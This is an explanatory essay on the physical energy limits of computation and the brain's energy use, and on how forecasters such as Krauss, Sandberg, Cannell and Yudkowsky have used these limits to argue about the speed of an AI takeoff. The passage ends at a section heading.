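# Energy efficiency limits as evidence about AI takeoff speed and AI incentives to acquire resources

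## How energy efficiency became an argument about AI takeoff

Brains and computers both give off heat as they compute, and physics limits how little energy a given computation can take. For at least a decade, people who forecast artificial intelligence (AI) have used those limits to argue about when machines could match the human brain, or how far and how fast they could surpass it. Forecasters usually compare machines with the brain because it is the only existing proof that human-level intelligence can run on 10 to 20 watts.

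Forecasters use "takeoff" to mean the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability. A hard takeoff would last days, weeks or at most months, while a slow one would last years or decades. An intelligence explosion is a takeoff driven by AI improving AI, with each advance speeding up the next.

### Units and terms

A joule is an amount of energy, and a watt is a rate of one joule per second, so a brain that draws 10 watts uses 864,000 joules in a day. Engineers count computation in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on floating-point numbers, the format computers use for fractions and very large values. FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures speed, and FLOP per joule (FLOP/J) measures energy efficiency. *Energetics of the brain and AI* (Sandberg 2016) uses the example of the Nvidia Titan X, a graphics processor (GPU) that performed 6.2 trillion FLOP/s on 250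 watts, or about 25 billion FLOP/J. Efficiency figures are comparable only at the same numerical precision, the number of bits used for each number, because an operation on 4-bit numbers uses less energy than one on 16-bit numbers.

An order of magnitude (OOM) is a factor of ten, so 6 OOM is a factor of a million, or about 20 doublings. Headroom is the factor by which efficiency could still improve before reaching a stated limit.

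### From arrival dates to takeoff speed

An early version of the energy argument was about when AI would match the human mind. In a contribution to Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), the physicist Lawrence Krauss estimated that a computer with the storage and processing capability of a human mind would draw more than 10 terawatts, within a factor of two of humanity's total power consumption. The brain uses about 10 watts. Closing this gap of 12 orders of magnitude would require 40 doublings of efficiency, which Krauss expected to take about 120 years at one doubling every three years.

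Sandberg, then a researcher at Oxford, answered that almost every number in this chain was uncertain. Measured efficiency had been doubling every 1.57 years, which alone cuts 120 years to about 63. Krauss's 10 terawatts also implied that a brain performs about 4 × 10^20 operations per second, when the median of one collection of estimates was 10^18. At 10^18 operations per second, on chips as efficient as the Titan X, the power needed falls from 10 terawatts to 40 megawatts. Sandberg's deeper objection was that an AI need not repeat the brain's operations. A person takes an hour to sort a list of a thousand items, while a computer takes microseconds, because the two represent the list so differently.

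Krauss measured the gap between chips and the brain, but takeoff depends on the gap between the brain and the physical limit. Koichi Takahashi, a researcher at the Japanese institute RIKEN, came close to this version of the argument in a 2018 paper, which appeared in English as *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023). Takahashi listed thermodynamic efficiency among six constraints that could decide whether a self-improving AI pulls far ahead of everyone else. By his figures, physical law allows an ordinary device to match the brain's computation, but going far beyond human performance on conventional digital computers would take a great deal of energy.

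Jacob Cannell, an engineer with a background in GPU programming and deep learning, stated the inference in full in *Brain Efficiency* (2022), a long post on the forum LessWrong. If the brain falls 6 OOM short of the practical physical limits, hardware that has just caught up with it can still improve about a millionfold. Cannell put that at perhaps two decades of progress at the going rate of one doubling a year, though an intelligence explosion might compress it into a much shorter time. If the brain is already near those limits, matching it will use up most of the available improvement, leaving little to fuel a hard takeoff, and the takeoff will be slower. Human-level AI will also arrive late, close to the end of Moore's law, the long run of steady shrinkage in transistors.

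Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the best-known advocate of the idea that AI could take off within days, held the first view. He wrote in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) that the brain's computation is about half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit for its temperature (5.7 OOM, which later writers rounded to 6). He used the number to argue that engineers could in principle build a mind much more efficient than a human one. In the same essay, he ridiculed any attempt to predict when AGI will arrive from the brain's 20 watts. Cannell, not Yudkowsky, made the number part of the argument about takeoff speed, in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023), which lists brain inefficiency first among the assumptions behind Yudkowsky's forecast. Cannell thinks the figure is wrong for any conventional computer, and the two camps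 have argued over the physics ever since.

### An accounting identity

Three days after that post, in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (2023), Cannell wrote down what a sudden takeoff would have to increase. Total intelligence, *I*, is limited by something like the smaller of two products:

$$I \le \min\left(\frac{I}{\text{FLOP}} \times \frac{\text{FLOP}}{\text{joule}} \times \text{joules},\;\; \frac{I}{\text{FLOP}} \times \frac{\text{FLOP}}{\text{dollar}} \times \text{dollars}\right)$$

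Cannell suggests measuring *I* by how informative an agent's possible actions now are about the later state of the world, which quantifies its capacity to steer events. The products also work with any other measure of useful output. Intelligence per FLOP is software efficiency, or how much a program gets out of each operation. FLOP per joule is the hardware's energy efficiency, and FLOP per dollar is its cost efficiency. The last factor in each product is the supply of energy or money.

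To illustrate how the minimum works, suppose that two laboratories run the same program on the same chips for one day, and that "intelligence" is the number of problems solved. Each has a grid connection that delivers 10^10 joules a day, or about 116 kilowatts, and they differ only in budget.

| | Laboratory A | Laboratory B |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP needed per problem | 10^15 | 10^15 |
| FLOP per joule | 10^12 | 10^12 |
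| Joules available | 10^10 | 10^10 |
| FLOP per dollar | 10^18 | 10^18 |
| Dollars available | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Problems the energy allows | 10 million | 10 million |
| Problems the money allows | 100 million | 1 million |
| Problems solved | 10 million | 1 million |

Laboratory A is limited by energy. Chips with twice the FLOP/J would double its output, but a larger budget would add nothing until someone enlarged the grid connection. Laboratory B is limited by money, so a more efficient chip helps only by making each FLOP cheaper, which it does slightly because electricity is part of the cost. Software that solves a problem in half the operations doubles the output of both laboratories, because both outputs are proportional to intelligence per FLOP.

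Laboratory A is short of energy because its cable is too thin to carry more. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, its whole day's supply would cost only about 280 dollars. A site also can't use all the energy it buys for computation. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) caps usable computing power at the fraction of the facility's draw that remains after conversion and cooling losses. If a site loses 10 percent in conversion and its cooling plant needs one watt for every four watts of heat it removes, a 100-megawatt supply leaves at most 72 megawatts for computation.

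The identity treats intelligence per FLOP as fixed, which is an important simplification. Takahashi points out that the computation needed for many prediction problems grows polynomially or exponentially with the size of the problem, so extra computing power generally brings only a logarithmic gain. A millionfold improvement in hardware therefore need not produce a millionfold improvement in anything that matters for a takeoff.

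### Three questions inside the argument

Inferring takeoff speed from the brain's efficiency involves three separate questions: how far efficiency can rise, how fast it can rise, and whether energy is the scarce factor.

Physics bears most directly on how far a takeoff could go. It can put a ceiling on FLOP per joule, but nobody has derived a comparable ceiling on intelligence per FLOP. Sandberg illustrates how much room for improvement there can be in software with two ways of simulating a neuron. A detailed simulation of its ion currents takes about 1,200 FLOP per simulated millisecond, while a simplified model that reproduces much the same firing takes 13. Cannell expects little room for improvement in software either, arguing that evolution and human engineers have converged on similar neural networks, but he describes this argument as softer and less quantitative than his argument about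 hardware.

The speed of hardware improvement depends on manufacturing and experiments as well as on physical limits. Cannell stresses that new GPUs take months or years to bring to production, and Takahashi adds that new hardware requires physical experiments, which run at the pace of whatever they test. In the discussion under *Brain Efficiency*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes used this point against Cannell's inference, arguing that if a hard takeoff lasts months at most, better chips will arrive too late to contribute much to it. He expected any fast jump to come from better code, more or better training, or running the system on more of the chips that already exist. This weakens both halves of Cannell's inference, because a lot of room for hardware improvement allows large gains but not necessarily fast ones, and little room rules out only one of several routes to a fast takeoff.

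Vaniver, a commenter in the same discussion, compared brains with birds, which fly a long way per calorie. Airliners fly faster by burning large amounts of cheap fuel, and nobody had to match a bird's efficiency to build them. Brains evolved when calories were scarce and cooling was hard, whereas a data centre can draw more watts. Cannell replied that each human-level agent would need about one kilowatt, or some 2,000 dollars a year for power and cooling. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo thought this figure settled the question against Cannell, since 2,000 dollars is trivial beside what such an agent could earn. Cannell granted that energy would probably not be a tight economic constraint on the first human-level systems, but maintained that it limits how many the world can run, because electricity supply and chip production are hard to expand quickly.

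The two positions are compatible, because one concerns the energy use of a single agent and the other concerns total energy use. The case for scarcity is stronger at the largest scale. Zhu and Zhu (2026) argue in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* that if computation keeps growing exponentially, the main bottleneck of the coming decades will be thermodynamics and the Earth's finite capacity to absorb heat, ahead of data or capital. That conclusion depends on the growth continuing, and it does not directly apply to a takeoff that lasts a few months.

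### Headroom below which limit?

A good deal of the quarrel between Cannell and his critics came from the word "limit", which can refer to three different things.

The nearest limit is that of present chip technology. Nearly all processors use CMOS transistor circuits, which engineers can refine only so far before the transistors and the wires between them stop improving. The next limit applies to any irreversible computer, whatever its parts. Irreversible computers, which include today's chips and the brain, discard information as they run, along with the energy used to represent it. Erasing one bit must release a minimum amount of heat, called the Landauer limit, which is about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules at room temperature. The remaining case is reversible computers, which would avoid erasing information and recover most of the energy in their signals, so the Landauer limit would no longer set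 their minimum energy use. They would have other drawbacks, such as lower speed, greater size or less tolerance of noise, and whether anyone can build a useful one is an open question.

Whether 6 OOM of headroom exists can depend on which limit is used. Cannell supposes that the brain performs about 10^14 synaptic operations per second on 10 watts, where a synaptic operation is the effect of one nerve impulse arriving at one connection between neurons. Each operation then uses 10^-13 joules, and a millionfold improvement would reduce that to 10^-19 joules, still some 35 times the Landauer limit for a single bit. But a synaptic operation does more than erase one bit, and Cannell calculates that no irreversible machine could do the same work reliably with so little energy. A reversible machine perhaps could. So on his account, Yudkowsky's figure is false for conventional computers and could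 be true only for reversible ones, which will play no part in a near-term takeoff.

In *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023), a critic writing as DaemonicSigil objected to Cannell's wording. The post argues that an appeal to thermodynamics carries nearly the authority of a mathematical proof, whereas Cannell's case relied on engineering judgements that future inventors may overturn, such as the impracticality of superconducting wires. Cannell conceded in the replies that he should say "limits for conventional computation", but denied that this damaged his argument, which was about an AI improving itself on ordinary GPUs in the near future. Fundamental physical limits matter little in practice for hardware on that timescale, and *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) describes Landauer-scale figures as "conceptual yardsticks far beyond current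 hardware".

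## The minimum energy that computation requires

Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, proposed the Landauer limit in 1961. The argument for it uses only the second law of thermodynamics and a count of physical states, so the limit applies to transistors, neurons and any other memory that loses information.

### Why erasing a bit releases heat

A bit is a physical system with two distinguishable states, such as a capacitor with or without charge. Resetting a bit puts it in state 0 whichever state it started in, so nobody can recover the old value by inspecting the bit.

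Such mergers cannot happen at the level of atoms. Frank (2019), in *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle*, explains that two different microscopic states of an isolated system always develop into two different later states. If they could merge, total entropy (a measure of uncertainty about the exact physical state) would fall, breaking the second law. So once the bit no longer holds the difference between the two histories, that difference must have passed into the random motion of the surrounding atoms, as heat.

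Four steps give the amount:

1. Before the reset, the bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A system with *W* equally likely states has entropy *k* ln *W*, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. The bit's entropy is *k* ln 2.
2. After the reset only one state is possible, so the bit's entropy is zero.
3. Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least *k* ln 2.
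4. Surroundings at absolute temperature *T* gain entropy *Q*/*T* when they absorb heat *Q*. Hence

$$Q \ge kT \ln 2$$

At 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, *kT* is 4.14 × 10^-21 joules. Multiplying by ln 2, or 0.693, gives the 2.9 × 10^-21 joules mentioned earlier. This equals 0.018 electronvolts (eV), a unit physicists often use for such small energies. One eV is the energy an electron gains in crossing one volt. At this limit, one joule can erase about 3.5 × 10^20 bits. Some papers instead give the limit as 4 × 10^-21 joules, which omits the factor of ln 2.

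Ordinary logic erases information even when a program contains no reset instruction. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both of its inputs are 1, so three of the four possible input pairs produce 0. If the four pairs are equally likely, the inputs hold two bits of information and the output holds 0.81. A gate that keeps only its output therefore loses 1.19 bits and must release at least 3.4 × 10^-21 joules. Adding two 32-bit numbers and keeping only the sum loses about 32 bits.

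Frank adds that discarding a bit causes a permanent loss only if the bit is correlated with others. A random bit unrelated to anything else is already entropy, so moving it into the surroundings creates no new entropy, and a machine could in principle reverse the transfer. But computers mostly erase bits that they have calculated from other bits. Such a bit is correlated with its inputs, and once it turns into heat, thermal motion scrambles the correlation beyond recovery. A machine that still holds the inputs can avoid this loss by using them to return the calculated bit to zero without discarding any information.

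### Measuring the limit

For half a century the heat was too small to measure. A group in Lyon first measured it in 2012, and *Information and thermodynamics* (Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto, 2015) gives the full account. The group stored a bit in the position of a glass bead two thousandths of a millimetre across, suspended in water. A laser beam jumping between two spots 10,000 times a second created two traps side by side, and the bead sat in the left one for 0 or the right one for 1. The energy barrier between the traps was more than 8 *kT*, high enough to hold the bead in place for about 3,000 seconds.

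To erase the bit, the experimenters dimmed the laser until the barrier fell to 2.2 *kT*. They then moved the water past the traps so that its drag pushed the bead to the left. Finally, they stopped the water and raised the barrier again. They tracked the bead with a camera throughout and calculated the heat from the force and the bead's movement, averaging over a few hundred erasures at each setting.

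Slower pushes released less heat on average. The excess over the limit shrank in proportion to 1/duration, and the fitted curve levelled off at 0.72 *kT*, compared with a predicted 0.693 *kT*. On the same curve, a push lasting 10 seconds releases about 1.5 *kT* and one lasting 40 seconds about 0.9 *kT*. The limit applies only to the average, and some single erasures released less heat than the limit because a random kick from the water had moved the bead in the right direction.

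The measurement was delicate, with error bars of 0.15 *kT*. The group counted only successful erasures and relied on simulations to show that moving the barrier added little heat. Experiments on other kinds of memory have since given compatible results. *Experimental verification of Landauer's principle in erasure of nanomagnetic memory bits* (2014) found agreement within two standard deviations in tiny magnets, which are closer to a practical storage device than a bead in water. Frank calls the experimental confirmations unsurprising, since the limit follows from physics that is more than a century old.

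### The costs of reliability and speed

A working computer needs much more than 0.018 eV to hold a bit. Thermal motion constantly jostles the memory, and the chance that it pushes a bit over a barrier of energy *E* is roughly

$$p_{\text{error}} \approx e^{-E/kT}$$

| Barrier energy | Multiple of the Landauer limit | Chance of error at 300 K |
|---|---|---|
| 0.018 eV | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 eV | 6 | 0.02 |
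| 1 eV | 56 | 1.6 × 10^-17 |
| 1.5 eV | 84 | 6 × 10^-26 |

With a barrier equal to the Landauer limit, a bit is as likely to be wrong as right. Even 1 eV is too little for a large chip. If 10^11 transistors each switch a billion times a second, an error rate of 1.6 × 10^-17 produces about 1,600 errors a second. Raising the barrier to 1.5 eV reduces that to one error every two days, so once the barrier is high, making the chip more reliable takes little extra energy. The Lyon bead follows the same exponential law. Lowering its barrier by 5.8 *kT* should make it jump about 330 times as often, and its typical waiting time fell from 3,000 seconds to about 10.

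Signals in ordinary chips carry far more energy than this, because each signal must charge wires and several transistors at once. *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS* (Frank and Edwards, 2023) cites an industry projection that the energy of a typical signal will stop falling at about 1,250 eV around 2030.

Computing faster takes additional energy. The Lyon group's excess heat was 8.15 *kT* divided by the duration of the push in seconds, so by that formula a push lasting a tenth of a second would release more than 80 *kT*. Transistors are far smaller and faster than a bead in water, and their constants are different, but they also waste more energy when they switch faster.

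None of this raises the Landauer limit itself. For a reset that succeeds with probability *p*, the minimum heat is

$$Q \ge kT\left[\ln 2 + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p)\right]$$

Resetting a bit with 80 percent reliability can release as little as 0.19 *kT* of heat. The minimum rises only from 0.685 *kT* at 99.9 percent reliability to 0.693 *kT* at certainty, even though near-perfect reliability requires a high energy barrier.

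A machine can erase a bit without losing all the energy that represents it, just as regenerative brakes return some of a car's kinetic energy to the battery while friction brakes turn all of it into heat. Cannell's estimates in *Brain Efficiency* assume that a reliable bit operation requires about 1 eV, some 50 times the Landauer limit. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* objects that the equation behind this figure, from an earlier paper by Frank, assumes that the machine loses all of the bit's energy. Cannell replied that every conventional computer does lose all of it.

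Frank and Edwards agree that thermal noise sets a strict minimum on a signal's energy, but see no fundamental reason why that energy must become heat. Avoiding that heat loss would require a different kind of circuit.

### Computing without erasing

Charles Bennett, also at IBM, showed that a computer can carry out any calculation without erasing information. It runs the calculation forward and keeps every intermediate result. It then copies the answer into blank memory and runs the calculation backward, which returns each intermediate bit to zero and leaves only the original input and the answer.

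Checking whether three input bits, *a*, *b* and *c*, are all 1 shows how this "uncomputing" works. The machine also has a spare bit *s* and a result bit *r*, which both start at 0. It needs only one kind of operation, the Toffoli gate, which flips a target bit if two other bits are both 1.

1. Flip *s* if *a* and *b* are both 1. Now *s* holds "*a* AND *b*".
2. Flip *r* if *s* and *c* are both 1. Now *r* holds the answer.
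3. Repeat step 1. If the first pass flipped *s*, the second flips it back, so *s* is 0 again.

Each step is its own inverse, so it never maps two different states to the same state. The machine used the inputs that determined *s* to clear it without erasing information. An irreversible computer would have needed two gates instead of three and could have erased *s* at any time.

The overhead is larger for long calculations. Quanta Magazine (2025) notes that running everything backward takes twice as long as an ordinary computation. Bennett found in 1989 that designers could trade memory against running time, and others have since reduced the amount of both required. The original input also stays in memory, and erasing it would use at least the Landauer limit of energy for each bit of information it holds. This is relatively little energy if the calculation has many steps and a short input.

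### Recovering the charge

Reversible logic on its own saves almost nothing in an ordinary chip, where circuit losses are thousands of times greater than the Landauer limit. In a CMOS circuit, a signal is electric charge on a small capacitance *C* at voltage *V*. An ordinary gate connects this capacitance abruptly to the power supply, then abruptly to ground, and each connection turns ½*CV*² of energy into heat. A better transistor doesn't reduce this loss, because the full voltage still drives the current at the start.

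Engineers can avoid most of this loss by raising the supply voltage gradually, so that it stays only slightly ahead of the voltage on the capacitance. If the charging path has resistance *R* and the ramp lasts a time *t* much longer than *RC*, the heat is about

$$E \approx \frac{RC}{t}\,CV^2$$

Raising the voltage over a time 100 times longer than *RC* loses a fiftieth of the energy that an abrupt switch loses. Lowering it just as slowly returns the charge to the supply. Engineers call this adiabatic switching. The supply's voltage must rise and fall regularly, and the supply must store the returned energy between cycles, so it usually contains a resonator, an electrical counterpart of a pendulum.

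Charge recovery also requires reversible logic. To withdraw charge gently, the circuit must open a path to a supply that is already at the same voltage as the signal, and the right path depends on whether the signal is a 0 or a 1. A circuit that has discarded the information that determined the signal cannot select that path. According to *RENESIS* (2026), which describes a tool for converting ordinary circuit designs into reversible ones, no such path exists unless the circuit uncomputes the state. The conversion adds spare lines, leftover outputs and extra steps, so the tool calculates for each design whether the recovered energy outweighs this overhead.

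Transistors leak current even when they are off, so slowing a circuit down cannot reduce its energy loss to zero. If each operation takes time *t*, the switching loss per operation falls as 1/*t* while the leakage loss grows in proportion to *t*, so the total is *a*/*t* + *bt* for some constants *a* and *b*. The total is lowest when the two terms are equal, and slowing the circuit beyond that point makes it less efficient.

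Above that point, the energy an adiabatic circuit loses per operation is roughly proportional to its speed. A chip at half speed loses half as much energy per operation and performs half as many operations, so it draws a quarter of the power. Hannah Earley, a co-founder of the London start-up Vaire, told FirstPrinciples that two such chips would match the speed of the original for half the power bill. But the buyer has to pay for twice as many chips, and a hundredfold saving would take a hundred times as many. In Cannell's identity, this raises FLOP per joule but lowers FLOP per dollar, so it helps only where electricity is scarcer than money.

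### What the prototypes have measured

Engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built reversible test chips in the 1990s. DeBenedictis (2026), in *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic*, counts about a dozen programmes that have made adiabatic CMOS chips. Many of the chips worked as expected, but no programme scaled its design to the complexity of a commercial product. DeBenedictis blames the inductor, the coil that stores energy in the resonator. As much current flows in and out of a reversible chip as through an ordinary one, so a coil with even modest resistance wastes much of the energy that the logic saves.

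The most advanced measured result comes from Ice River, a chip that Vaire tested in August 2025. It used about 30 percent less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. Frank, who now works at Vaire, describes it as the first to put reversible logic and a resonating power supply on the same piece of silicon.

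Vaire measures performance by a recovery factor, the energy in the logic divided by the energy lost per cycle. Vaire's *The Technology of Near-Zero Energy Computing* gives the share of energy recovered as 1 − 1/factor. An ordinary chip has a factor of 1, so it recovers nothing. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing*, a summary of a report in EE Times, gives factors of 1.77 for a bank of capacitors and 1.41 for an adder, at 500 million cycles a second. At those factors, the circuits recover 44 and 29 percent of the energy, and the second figure agrees with the 30 percent in Science News. Simulations had predicted a factor of 2.

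An adder is much simpler than a processor. In eeNews Europe's *Vaire tips reversible resonator circuit*, Earley said the team deliberately kept the logic simple, using shift registers and adders, to concentrate on the resonator. A second chip is meant to compete on performance, power and area. The news list on Vaire's website, which runs to September 2026, includes no measurements from that second chip.

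Larger savings have been shown only in simulation. *Evaluating Positive Feedback Adiabatic Logic in 16nm FinFET with a Realistic Power-Clock* (2026) simulated small circuits in a modern manufacturing process and found that they used as little as about a fifth of the energy of standard CMOS, at reduced speed. Frank and Edwards projected gains of up to nearly 400 times, with the largest gains in very low-power chips. The gap between that projection and the 1.41-fold gain shown in hardware indicates roughly how much engineering remains. DeBenedictis proposes replacing ordinary coils with superconducting ones, which would suit the small chips that control quantum computers at very low temperatures, but a high-end AI accelerator such as Nvidia's B200 would need hundreds of layers of the superconducting material.

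*Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (Markov, 2014) gives a more general reason for doubt. Conventional chips lose 30 to 60 percent of their energy in wires and in the repeaters that boost signals along them, and making the gates logically reversible does not reduce that loss. This objection is strong against reversible logic alone but weaker against adiabatic circuits, which recover charge from the wires as well as from the transistors. Frank's group at Sandia National Laboratories simulated adiabatic shift registers with a wiring load at every connection, and their losses still fell steeply at low speeds. However, those wires were short and local, and nobody has yet shown the same recovery across a full-sized processor.

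### Why refrigeration gives no free gain

The Landauer limit is proportional to temperature, so cooling a computer seems an easy way to lower it. At 4.2 kelvin, the temperature of liquid helium, erasing a bit need release only 4.0 × 10^-23 joules, one seventy-first of the figure at 300 kelvin. On Earth, however, a refrigerator must pump that heat back up to room temperature. The second law also sets the least work *W* needed to move heat *Q* from a cold temperature *T*~c~ to a warm one *T*~h~:

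$$W \ge Q\left(\frac{T_h}{T_c} - 1\right)$$

Adding the heat itself, the total energy per erased bit is at least

$$Q + W \ge kT_c \ln 2 \times \frac{T_h}{T_c} = kT_h \ln 2$$

If a computer is cooled below room temperature with a perfect refrigerator, the minimum energy for computing and cooling together is exactly the room-temperature limit. This is why Frank defines *T* as the temperature of the heat sink, where the heat finally ends up. Real refrigerators need several times the ideal amount of work.

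*Approaching Landauer's limit in a single superconducting vortex memory bit* (Fridman, Keren and colleagues, October 2026) estimates the energy lost in moving a vortex, a tiny whirlpool of current, between two neighbouring positions in a niobium film. The researchers pushed the vortex back and forth with an oscillating current at 4.2 kelvin and calculated the energy loss from how far its movement lagged behind the force. In the best case, each cycle used 1.6 × 10^-22 joules, about four times the Landauer limit. However, the current only moved the vortex between positions without erasing the bit. In their simulations, a real erasure used energy within a factor of ten of the limit.

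Counting the energy used by an ideal refrigerator raises the 1.6 × 10^-22 joules to 1.1 × 10^-20, which is four times the Landauer limit at room temperature. *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'* (Amir, 2026) reports a claimed millionfold advantage over today's chips and notes that refrigeration shrinks it considerably. Ideal refrigeration alone would divide that advantage by 71, to about 14,000-fold. This is still large, but the comparison is between a single memory element and chips that also have to move and process data.

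Cooling can still help machines that operate far above the Landauer limit, because cold transistors leak less and can run at lower voltages, and some materials become superconducting. DeBenedictis expects cold operation to allow a supply of 0.4 volts instead of 1.0, which reduces *CV*² by a factor of 6.25. At 77 kelvin, the temperature of liquid nitrogen, ideal refrigeration multiplies energy use by 3.9, which leaves a small gain before counting the losses of a real refrigerator. At 4.2 kelvin the multiplier is 71, which far exceeds the saving from the lower voltage.

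A computer can lower the limit itself only by sending its heat somewhere colder. Air and water on Earth are within a few tens of degrees of 300 kelvin, but a machine in deep space could radiate heat to a sky at about 3 kelvin, and the sky will get colder as the universe expands.

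## How much energy the brain uses and how much it computes

To compare the brain's energy efficiency with that of a chip or with a physical limit, forecasters divide the brain's computation per second by its power consumption. Physiologists know the power consumption to within about a factor of two. Estimates of the computation differ by a factor of 10,000 or more, because neuroscientists do not know which of the brain's processes matter to its performance and forecasters disagree about what to count.

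### Twenty watts or ten

The brain makes up about 2 percent of body weight but uses about 20 percent of the energy the body burns at rest. A resting adult burns roughly 1,300 to 1,900 kilocalories a day, or 63 to 92 watts, so the brain uses roughly 13 to 18 watts. Jamadar, Behler and colleagues (2025), in *The metabolic costs of cognition*, put the brain's power use at about 17 watts.

The usual estimate that the brain uses 20 watts agrees with measurements of how much glucose it consumes. The brain gets almost all its energy from glucose, and the neuroscientist Peter Lennie cites a median consumption of 77 milligrams a minute for young adults in *The Cost of Cortical Computation* (2003). Burning a gram of glucose releases about 15.6 kilojoules, so the brain uses 1,200 joules a minute, or 20 watts.

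Cannell's *Brain Efficiency* uses a figure of 10 watts for the brain, an old round number that National Geographic's *You're a Dim Bulb* traces to the poet Paul Valéry. The figure is still reasonable for the energy that brain cells can use, because they lose about half the energy in glucose as heat when they convert it into ATP, the molecule that powers their pumps and other machinery. At Lennie's yield of 30 ATP molecules per molecule of glucose, 20 watts of glucose supplies about 11 watts of ATP.

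Two narrower measures of the brain's energy use also give about 10 watts. The neocortex, the folded outer layer that does much of the work of perception and reasoning, takes 44 percent of the brain's glucose, or 8.8 watts. According to *Non-signalling energy use in the developing rat brain* (Engl, Jolivet and colleagues, 2016), only about half of the brain's energy use is directly related to information processing. These reductions overlap, so an author who starts from 10 watts and then subtracts maintenance may be counting the energy in ATP, while one who starts from 20 watts is counting the energy in food. A processor's rated power excludes losses at the power station, so 10 watts is the closer comparison.

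### Where the energy goes

Pumps in a neuron's membrane push sodium out and draw potassium in, which keeps a voltage across the membrane. When the neuron fires, channels open and ions rush through, producing a brief electrical pulse, or spike. The spike travels along the axon, the neuron's output fibre, to its synapses. There it can release a chemical transmitter, usually glutamate, which opens channels in the next neuron. The pumps then use energy from ATP to move the ions back, so physiologists can calculate how much energy each event uses from the number of ions it moves.

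Attwell and Laughlin (2001), in *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain*, estimated how much energy signaling uses in rodents. For a spike, they multiplied the membrane's capacitance by the change in voltage to get the smallest charge that could produce it. They then multiplied by four because, in the squid's giant axon, sodium flows in while potassium is already flowing out, which cancels much of the current. The sodium-potassium pump uses one ATP molecule for every three sodium ions it expels. For synapses, they started from measured currents and added the energy used to release and recycle the transmitter.

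By this estimate, spikes took 47 percent of the signalling energy, the effects of glutamate on receiving neurons 34 percent, the resting voltage 13 percent and glutamate recycling 3 percent. Later measurements showed that mammalian neurons waste much less current than squid axons. *Updated energy budgets for neural computation in the neocortex and cerebellum* (Howarth, Gleeson and Attwell, 2012) therefore replaced the factor of 4 with 1.24. If the old budget totals 100 units, this change reduces the energy used by spikes from 47 units to about 15, and the total to about 68. Spikes then take 21 percent of the total and the effects of glutamate on receiving neurons 50 percent.

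The revised budget, which allots a quarter of its total to maintenance, comes to 27 micromoles of ATP per gram per minute, still below the 33 to 50 measured in rats. Howarth and colleagues attribute most of the gap to uncertainty about maintenance. A later review, *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand*, adds that recycling the tiny sacs that hold transmitter may use more energy than the budgets allow.

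Maintenance takes a much larger share of energy in white matter, the insulated fibres that connect distant brain regions. Signalling accounts for about 70 percent of the energy used in grey matter but only 18 percent in white matter. To identify the maintenance processes, Engl and colleagues blocked one process at a time in slices of young rat brain and measured the fall in oxygen use. Rebuilding two components of the cells' internal scaffolding accounted for 25 and 22 percent of consumption, and making lipids accounted for another 18 percent. A chip uses no energy for such maintenance after it is manufactured, so comparing its running power with the brain's total power includes the brain's repairs as well as its computation.

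### How energy limits firing

Lennie adapted the rodent budget to human cortex, where neurons have longer fibres and more synapses, and used it to work out how often neurons can afford to fire:

1. Human cortex consumes enough glucose to make 3.4 × 10^21 ATP molecules a minute.
2. Blocking the sodium pump cuts the brain's energy use by about half, so the pumps use about 1.7 × 10^21.
3. Maintaining the resting voltage takes 1.3 × 10^21, which leaves 3.9 × 10^20 for reversing the ion flows caused by spikes.
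4. Each spike costs the pumps 2.2 × 10^9 ATP molecules, and the cortex has 1.9 × 10^10 neurons.

Dividing by 60 to convert minutes to seconds gives the average firing rate:

$$\frac{3.9 \times 10^{20}}{60 \times 1.9 \times 10^{10} \times 2.2 \times 10^{9}} \approx 0.16 \text{ spikes per second per neuron}$$

At an average of 0.16 spikes a second, only about one neuron in 312 can fire at 50 spikes a second, a rate typical of a strong signal, and only if all the others stay silent. An average of 1.8 spikes a second would make the cortex use more energy than the whole brain normally does.

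The energy left for spikes is a small difference between two large numbers, so a 10 percent error in the energy used at rest would change the result by a third. When Lennie set several uncertain values to favour low-energy spikes, the average firing rate rose from 0.16 to 0.94 spikes per second. The original calculation also used the squid factor. Replacing only that factor with 1.24 reduces the energy per spike and raises the original average from 0.16 to about 0.22.

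Other neuroscientists use much higher firing rates. The rodent energy budgets use 4 spikes a second, and Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take To Think?* gives the same average. Part of the difference may be that human neurons fire less often than rodent neurons, since human cortex uses only a third as much glucose per gram as rat cortex and each human spike uses over three times as much energy. Electrodes also find active neurons more easily than quiet ones, which may inflate the recorded rates. The disagreement matters for AI forecasts because many estimates of the brain's computation multiply the number of synapses by the average firing rate.

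### Communication and computation

In *Communication Consumes 35 Times More Energy Than Computation in the Human Cortex* (2021), William Levy and Victoria Calvert divided the brain's signalling energy between computation and communication. They counted combining incoming signals within a neuron as computation, and spikes and transmitter release as communication. Of the brain's 20 watts, they attributed 0.1 watts to computation in the cortex and 3.5 watts to communication.

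The ratio of communication energy to computation energy depends heavily on what counts as computation. At 35 to 1, computation uses less than 3 percent of the combined energy, yet Howarth and colleagues attribute half of the signalling energy in rat cortex to the receiving side of synapses. In an earlier paper, Levy, Berger and Fleidervish (2014) used a narrower definition of computation and attributed 99.998 percent of the energy to communication, a ratio of about 50,000 to 1. At either ratio, computation in the narrow sense uses little of the energy, so an estimate of the brain's efficiency that includes only computation will look far better than one based on the brain's full power.

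### Effortful thought costs little extra

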